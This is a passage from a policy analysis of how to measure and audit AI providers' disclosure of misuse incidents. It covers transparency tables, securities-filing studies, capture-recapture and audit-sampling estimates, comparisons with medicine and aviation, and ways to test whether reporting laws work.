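The Forum doesn't want participation in such sharing to create a legal duty to report, so six companies could know about a danger that no government has heard of.

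In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and used shared material to develop guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum says this has made members' models safer. It doesn't say how many items members shared, so outsiders can't judge how much the channel is used.

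### Good reasons to hold a case back

Publishing a case tells the culprits that someone has found them. If the police are about to seize a group's servers, the company should wait to publish. The Russian espionage group could also rebuild its malware quickly, so a published list of its tools might soon be out of date, and it might show the group what to change.

Other attackers can learn from a detailed report, and the Forum has material it considers too sensitive to publish. This reason for withholding details is weaker when the method is already known. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attack in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did.

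Companies also have to protect innocent people. The staff of the Social Research Center seem to have done their research in good faith, and naming them could ruin their careers. Investigators can also blame the wrong organization. OpenAI thought the people behind the tariff campaign were probably supporting the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but couldn't establish which institution they worked for.

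These are reasons to delay a report or leave out details. They seldom justify hiding the number of cases, since publishing a total would not alert any particular offender. They are also easy to abuse, because a company embarrassed by how much its model helped a criminal could cite an active investigation and no outsider could check. A regulator could require companies to report withheld cases confidentially, each with a reason for withholding it and a date for reconsidering publication.

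### A minimal table

Companies could make their numbers usable by publishing one table every six months. The table would list the number of cases, with a case defined as one person or one group working together, however many accounts they use. The invented figures below show how it would work.

| Type and severity | Flags | Cases reviewed | Cases confirmed | Accounts banned | Cases referred to authorities | Cases published |
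|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, all | 200,000 | 4,000 | 600 | 2,500 | 55 | 8 |
| Cyberattacks, severe | – | – | 50 | 400 | 40 | 6 |
| Influence operations, all | 20,000 | 500 | 80 | 1,600 | 12 | 5 |
| Influence operations, severe | – | – | 5 | 300 | 5 | 4 |
| Spam and unsupported countries | 12 million | 20,000 | 15,000 | 11 million | 0 | 0 |

The severe rows start with confirmed cases because nobody knows how serious a case is until a person has read it. In the last row, software issues most of the bans without any review.

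This company published 13 cases and banned about 11 million accounts, or one case for every 850,000 bans. But it published 10 of its 55 severe cases (18%) and referred 45 (82%) to the authorities. Dividing total bans by published cases would have made a fairly open company look extremely secretive.

The table still doesn't show exactly how many of the 50 severe cyberattacks the company kept entirely to itself. The company referred 40 and published six, so the number could be anywhere from four, if it referred none of the published cases, to 10, if it referred all of them. A column for cases neither referred nor published would settle this. Referrals to the police, referrals to regulators and warnings to victims should also have separate columns.

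Each row should follow the same cases over time. If a company confirms a case in March and publishes it in September, it should update the figures for the first half of the year. Otherwise a company that publishes once a year will seem to alternate between secrecy and openness. If a row for severe cases has only one or two, the company could write "fewer than five" so that the culprits don't recognize themselves.

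The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies to report their content moderation in a common format. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies completed templates that include its own detection systems. These reports cover only the EU and, for Anthropic, only certain features of Claude. Regulators could use the same approach for misuse, starting with Anthropic's seven areas as the list of misuse types and adding threats of violence.

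Severity would be the hardest part to standardize. OpenAI's six-point scale measures how far propaganda spreads, so it can't be used to grade a password stealer. Companies should grade cases by the harm the user was trying to cause, because grading by the harm that occurred would make every attack they stopped early count as minor. A company could still make itself look better by calling severe cases minor, so an auditor would need to regrade a random sample of the confirmed cases.

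## Estimating the share of incidents that is disclosed

Companies listed on US stock exchanges rarely tell investors about specific AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched the securities filings of 21 such companies for 307 documented incidents and found that the companies had specifically identified four of them within a year. This is one of the few measured disclosure rates for AI, but all 307 incidents were already public. Estimating how many incidents stay secret requires other methods, and only the companies hold most of the necessary data.

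### Four incidents out of 307

Chincholikar and Chawla started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Their July 2026 copy held 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026. They dropped 400 whose organizations they couldn't confidently identify, 398 that named no particular organization, 243 at private companies, and 41 at foreign or delisted ones. If an incident involved several listed companies, they kept only one. For each remaining incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the next 12 months for terms describing the product, the technology and the harm.

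| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 194 of the 278 cases, even the general language matched only the technology or only the harm.

Most of the four incidents that companies disclosed to investors had cost them money or led to lawsuits. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business. Two incidents involved General Motors, one of them tied to a $478 million restructuring of its Cruise robotaxi business. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta.

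Four out of 307 incidents is 1.3%, with a 95% interval (Wilson's method) of 0.5% to 3.3%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the incidents as 307 independent decisions. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of them, and each company has its own view of what investors need to know. If Meta's lawyers decide that chatbot errors don't matter to investors, that one decision covers dozens of incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that a single product can also generate many incidents in the public databases.

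Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the sample to an effective size:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of incidents, and *m* is the average number of incidents per company, weighted toward the companies with the most incidents, which is about 56 in this sample. *ρ* measures how alike a company's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even if *ρ* is only 0.05, the 307 incidents carry as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.2% and 6.7%. Chincholikar and Chawla made a similar correction by resampling whole companies, which widened the interval for the share of incidents with any specific or legal disclosure (seven incidents) from 0.9–4.6% to 0.4–6.1%. The wider interval is still rough because the sample has only 21 companies.

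The search may also have missed some disclosures. To check, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing new. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.2%. If the search missed disclosures for 7.2% of all 300 incidents, about 22 more would have been disclosed, and the share with any specific or legal disclosure would be 9% instead of 2%.

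A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same figure. It pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 to companies with filings before and after the event. The companies had reported 33 of these, or 1.7%. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database and on many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

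Neither study shows that anyone broke the law, since companies have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Both leave out companies that don't file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the larger study except Alphabet.

Both studies could count only cases that had reached the press, which is their main limitation. If the 21 companies had completely hidden another 10,000 incidents, the result would still be four out of 307.

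### What to divide by

The disclosure rate is the share of qualifying incidents that a company disclosed to a named recipient within a stated time. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists what any reporting system has to specify, including which events count, who must report them and by when. If a law leaves these vague, no one can calculate its disclosure rate.

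An incident has to pass several stages before a company can report it, so the rate is also a product:

*D* = *l* × *f* × *c* × *d*

An incident is disclosed only if the provider has a log of it (*l*), monitoring flags the activity (*f*), a reviewer confirms that it qualifies (*c*), and the company reports it in time (*d*). Each letter stands for the share of incidents that pass that stage, out of those that passed the stage before. The table shows how many of 1,000 hypothetical incidents pass each stage.

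| Stage | Share that passes | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| The provider logs the activity | 90% | 900 |
| Monitoring flags it | 60% | 540 |
| A reviewer confirms that it qualifies | 70% | 378 |
| The company reports it to the regulator in time | 50% | 189 |

The regulator hears about only 19% of this company's incidents, although the company could truthfully say that it reports half of those it confirms. A law that made it report every confirmed case would raise the 19% only to 38%, because the other 622 incidents never reach the person who decides whether to report.

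The unit of counting can matter even more than the stage. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarize many people's conversations, so the 12 represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. A company that had disclosed six of the 12 entries might have disclosed half the cases or almost none.

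The total number of incidents is easier to establish in aviation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a count of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023, of which only 57% had a published final report. Outsiders can produce such a figure because airliner crashes are hard to hide, so they can count the crashes and then look for the reports. When a customer gets a password stealer from a chatbot, outsiders have no such visible event to count, so the total has to be estimated.

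### Two overlapping lists

The method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake also works on lists of incidents. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

Suppose a news database contains 60 cases of serious AI misuse from one year, a police register contains 40, and 12 cases are on both. The news database therefore caught 12 of the 40 police cases, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 200:

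*N* = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), which is 44% of all cases.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 shared cases. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95% interval of roughly 118 to 265. The known share could therefore be from 33% to 75%.

A worse problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent. A spectacular case draws the attention of both the people who report incidents and the people who look for them, so it is likely to be on both lists, while a dull one may be on neither. This inflates the overlap, so the method underestimates the total and overestimates the known share.

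The size of the error can be surprising. Suppose there are really 30 famous cases and 500 obscure ones.

| | All cases | In the news database | In the police register | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Obscure | 500 | 40 | 25 | 2 |
| Total | 530 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

Both lists and their overlap have the same totals in the last row as before, so the formula would still give 200 cases and a known share of 44%. The true share is 88 out of 530, or 17%.

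An analyst can recover the right answer by estimating famous and obscure cases separately, which gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 famous cases and 40 × 25 / 2 = 500 obscure ones. But the estimate of 500 depends on only two shared cases. It would fall to 333 with three shared cases and rise to 1,000 with one.

Other errors make the estimated total too high. If the police and the press use different names for the same gang, the analyst may fail to match two of the 12 shared cases. The estimated total then rises to 240 and the known share falls to 38%. Lists that cover different kinds of cases have a similar effect. A database of English-language news and a register kept by the Brazilian police would share few cases even if each were nearly complete in its own area.

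The existing public databases are poorly suited to this method. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. All three rely on published news, so an incident that no journalist covered cannot appear in any of them, and comparing their entries cannot reveal it. At best, the method would estimate how many incidents the press could have noticed.

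Provider and victim reports would make a better pair, because a hospital can discover a break-in without knowing what the provider's classifier flagged. California's portal already accepts reports from developers and the public, but there are probably still too few of either to compare.

### A random audit of flags

An auditor with access to a provider's records can measure the reporting stage directly. The auditor takes a random sample of flags, reads the activity behind each one, decides whether the law required a report, and checks whether the provider filed one.

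Suppose the sample contains 20 reportable cases and the company reported five of them. The estimated disclosure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 47%. This is enough to refute a company's claim that it reports nearly everything, but not to show that a company reporting 25% of cases does worse than one reporting 40%.

Most flags are not reportable. If one in 100 is, the auditor has to read about 2,000 flags to find 20 reportable cases. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either way would take about 72 reportable cases, or 7,200 flags. At five minutes per flag, the reading would take 600 hours, which is affordable for an audit of a company with billions in revenue.

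Auditors can save time by reading a larger share of the flags that look most serious, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose the 20 cases came from two groups:

| Group | Share of flags read | Reportable cases found | Of which reported | Estimated reportable cases | Estimated reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1 in 5 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| Low risk | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
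| Total | – | 20 | 5 | 1,050 | 120 |

The auditor still found five reported cases among 20, or 25%, but the weighted estimate of the company's rate is 120 out of 1,050, or 11%. The unweighted rate mostly reflects how the company handles its most alarming flags. The weighted estimate is fragile because the single reported case in the low-risk group represents 100 cases.

An audit of flags can't count the incidents that monitoring missed. Reading unflagged chats at random would hardly help, because incidents are so rare among them. If an auditor reads 10,000 unflagged chats and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. For a provider with a billion such chats, that could mean about 300,000 missed incidents.

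Planted cases work better. The regulator could hire testers to open 50 accounts and ask for forbidden help in the ways real offenders do, without telling the staff who review flags. If monitoring catches 30 of the accounts, it detects about 60% of such cases, with an interval of 46% to 72%. Multiplying this by the 25% from the simple audit gives an overall rate of 15%. Multiplying the two low ends gives 5% and the two high ends 34%, which is a cautious range. If the testers are clumsier than real offenders, monitoring will catch more of them and the estimated rate will be too high.

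### Cases whose time has not run out

Recent incidents are less likely to have been disclosed, partly because companies have had less time to disclose them. Suppose a provider confirmed 40 incidents over the past year and had published 13 of them by December 31. The disclosed share is about 33%, but some of the 40 incidents are only three months old.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical research, allows for cases observed for different lengths of time. For each age, it calculates the share of still-secret cases that the company then disclosed, counting only cases old enough to have been observed through that age.

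| Age of the case | Still secret at the start | Disclosed in this period | Share disclosed | Too recent to follow further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 40 | 8 | 20% | 12 |
| 3–6 months | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6 |
| 6–12 months | 10 | 1 | 10% | – |

The share of cases still undisclosed after a year is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 58%, so the company discloses about 42% of its cases within a year, not 33%. This assumes that it will treat its recent cases like its older ones. If it has recently become more secretive, the estimate will be too high.

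Only three of the 307 incidents had any specific or legal disclosure in securities filings within six months. By 12 months there were seven, and Chincholikar and Chawla found no more when they extended the search to 24 months. Some incidents were too recent to have a full year of filings, but excluding them raises the rate only from 2.3% to 2.8%, so a shortage of time does not explain the low figure.

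The choice of starting date can also change the results. Where the databases give both the date the harm began and the date under which they list the incident, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days for a quarter of incidents. They also checked whether a company had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type. Using the listed date instead of the date the harm began made 106 more incidents appear to follow a warning.

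The share of incidents that is disclosed cannot be estimated from a list that contains only disclosed cases. For example, the lags in the break-ins of 2026 all come from incidents that were eventually disclosed, so they show how long disclosure took but not how often it happened. The typical lag also looks shorter than it is, because a break-in from May 2026 that a company will reveal in 2028 is not yet on the list.

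### Measured rates in medicine and aviation

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because doctors often fail to report the side effects of drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that estimated how many go unreported. The studies searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checked what share of those side effects had reached the ordinary reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so typically 6% of side effects were reported.

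Even severe drug reactions can go largely unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring program. The same review gives much higher reporting rates for small groups of patients, so local practice seems to make a large difference.

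Some reporting systems capture a far larger share of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Pilots, airlines and airports can all report a bird strike, and at least 10 smaller systems supplement the main one. Reports from air traffic staff make up 7% of the database and add details to another 7% of entries that other sources also reported.

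| Event | Recipient | Number in the study | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects, median of many studies | Reporting systems | Varies | 6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | National monitoring program | 674 | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian center | Reporting system | 81 | 72% |
| Anaphylaxis from drugs other than antimicrobials | Reporting system | 80 | 48% |
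| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft, US | Aviation regulator | Estimated | 91% |
| Commercial air accidents, 2018–2023 | The public, in a final report | 269 | 57% |
| AI incidents at listed companies | Investors, in filings | 307 | 1.3% |

AI providers could fall almost anywhere in this range. Reporting should be easier for them than for doctors in one respect, because a provider can read exactly what its model did, while a doctor often can't tell whether a drug or the illness caused a symptom. But a provider that reports its own model's failure is reporting itself, whereas a doctor seldom made the drug. Bird strikes embarrass nobody, which may help to explain the 91%. The medical figures are most useful for showing that incidents won't necessarily come to light just because they are serious.

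### Whether a law raises disclosure

The simplest test of a reporting law is to compare the number of reports before and after it takes effect. A twelvefold rise, like the one in reports of child sex trafficking, is strong evidence, but a doubling could have many causes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents depends on how often people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. It also depends on how many incidents are detected, as these invented figures show.

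| | Incidents | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| The law doubles reporting | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| Only detection improves | 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| Only misuse grows | 2,000 | 20% | 10% | 40 |
| The law doubles reporting and halves incidents | 500 | 20% | 20% | 20 |

A regulator that saw only the last column could not tell whether the law had worked, the classifier had improved, or more incidents had occurred that year. The law achieves the most in the last row, where the count doesn't change. Such a case is plausible, since injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to a study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

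Companies keep changing their detection tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much each company invests in detection, and that the companies' criteria may change. Published totals of banned accounts have the same weakness.

Publicity can also increase reporting in a way that looks like the effect of a law. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* describes a study of US commercial aviation that found that accidents tend to precede increases in voluntary reporting. New York's law takes effect less than six months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so companies might report more in 2027 even without the law.

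Securities filings offer a useful check because disclosure in them rose sharply without any AI-specific rule from the US securities regulator. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, the share of companies that named any AI harm among their risks rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies added a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6% of these additions came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT and overlapped with a US executive order and two EU laws, and the researchers could not separate these influences. An evaluator who looked only at the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, might have credited it with much of the increase.

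### What breach-notification laws can teach

Laws that make companies report data breaches were easier to evaluate because US states adopted them separately, so researchers could compare states with different rules. Kesari's study, which linked mandatory reporting to fewer identity theft complaints, also used a measure that doesn't depend on companies, since consumers can complain whether or not a company admits to a breach. However, people who learn of a breach may be more likely to complain, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

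For AI, the equivalent might be insurance claims for cyberattacks or the number of hospitals that report break-ins. These would show whether harm fell, though they would include many attacks unrelated to AI.

Breach rules also show that disclosures can become less informative as companies make more of them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings were at first associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings regardless of their actual exposure. A law on AI incidents could have the same result if companies filed vague reports about everything to be safe.

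Enforcement may matter as much as the disclosure rule itself. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that disclosure about cybersecurity and cryptocurrency improved after prosecutions. They want listed companies to report material AI incidents as they have had to report material cyber incidents since 2023. If they are right about enforcement, a study of an AI law's first year, before anyone has paid a fine, could misleadingly find that the law has no effect.

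### Tests that could work with a handful of companies

The method used for breach laws is hard to apply to frontier AI. The same few developers sell in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so there is no group of similar companies outside the laws to compare them with. Even an ideal experiment would provide weak evidence with so few companies. If a government imposed a duty on three of six companies chosen by lot, the three with the largest increases in disclosure would all be in the chosen group one time in 20 by chance.

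Comparing incidents within a company is more promising. A law covers some types of incident and not others, so evaluators can see whether reporting rises more for the types it covers. Suppose a company reports 20% of both types before the law, then 50% of covered incidents and 30% of the others afterwards. The general trend explains 10 points of the 30-point rise for covered incidents, which leaves 20 points for the law. This estimate would understate the effect if the law also led the company to report incidents it didn't have to. It would overstate the effect if the company began labeling awkward cases as exempt, so an auditor would need to relabel a sample of incidents.

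California's definition is probably too narrow for this test, because a developer may go a year without a qualifying incident. The EU's broader definition, or the federal bills if they pass, would give evaluators more incidents to use.

Another test holds detection constant by running the same version of a classifier over stored logs from before and after the law. People then confirm the serious cases it finds, and the evaluator calculates what share of them the company reported in each period. If the share rises from 10% to 20%, better detection by the company may still explain part of the increase, because it can't report what it didn't notice. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the share among cases the company had confirmed. If that share rises too, people at the company made different decisions about the same kind of evidence, which is what a reporting duty is supposed to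 achieve.

This works only if the old logs still exist. A provider that deletes unflagged chats after 30 days will have no baseline unless someone draws and preserves a sample before the law takes effect. For New York, the deadline for doing so is the end of December 2026.

Reporting times are easier to check. If a company usually took three weeks to report an incident and, once a 72-hour rule applies, files most of its reports on the third day, the rule has almost certainly changed its behavior. But this is evidence only of faster reporting, because the company could meet every deadline and still report the same small share of its incidents.

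### What an auditor would need

Outsiders can't do most of this with public information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level facts about incidents, while developers and the companies that deploy their systems can collect the detailed records. A table of totals every six months would be enough to calculate a basic disclosure rate, but the corrections above require a file with one row per case and some figures about the system as a whole.

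| Data | What it allows the auditor to do |
|---|---|
| A numbered list of all flags, including those that reviewers closed | Draw a random sample and notice gaps |
| The version of the classifier behind each flag | Separate better detection from more misuse |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Check whether reviewers dismissed reportable cases |
| A case number that links related accounts | Count a gang once, however many accounts it opens |
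| Dates of the event, the flag, the confirmation and every disclosure | Compare cases of the same age and check deadlines |
| The recipient of each disclosure | Calculate separate rates for regulators, police, victims and the public |
| Monthly totals of conversations and agent runs | Adjust for growth in use |
| The number of logs deleted before the audit, and the customers with no logs | Estimate what the audit could not cover |
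| Results of planted tests | Estimate how many incidents monitoring misses |
| Reports from victims, police and other providers | Compare overlapping lists |

The auditor has to choose the sample. A company that picks its own 2,000 flags can leave out the embarrassing ones, and a company that knows in advance which month the auditor will examine can be more careful then. The list of flags should therefore be complete and fixed before the auditor draws from it.

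Most of the file contains no conversations. The auditor needs to read conversations only for the sampled flags, and can do so on the provider's premises without taking copies. Matching the provider's cases with police or hospital records is more sensitive, because it could reveal who is under investigation. The auditor could do the matching alone and tell each side only how many cases overlap.

The published result should make clear what it covers. For the audit in the earlier example, it might read: "Of the reportable cases it flagged, the company reported 25% to the regulator within 15 days (5 of 20 audited cases; 95% interval 11% to 47%). In planted tests, its monitoring flagged 30 of 50 cases." The 25% alone would leave out incidents the company never noticed.
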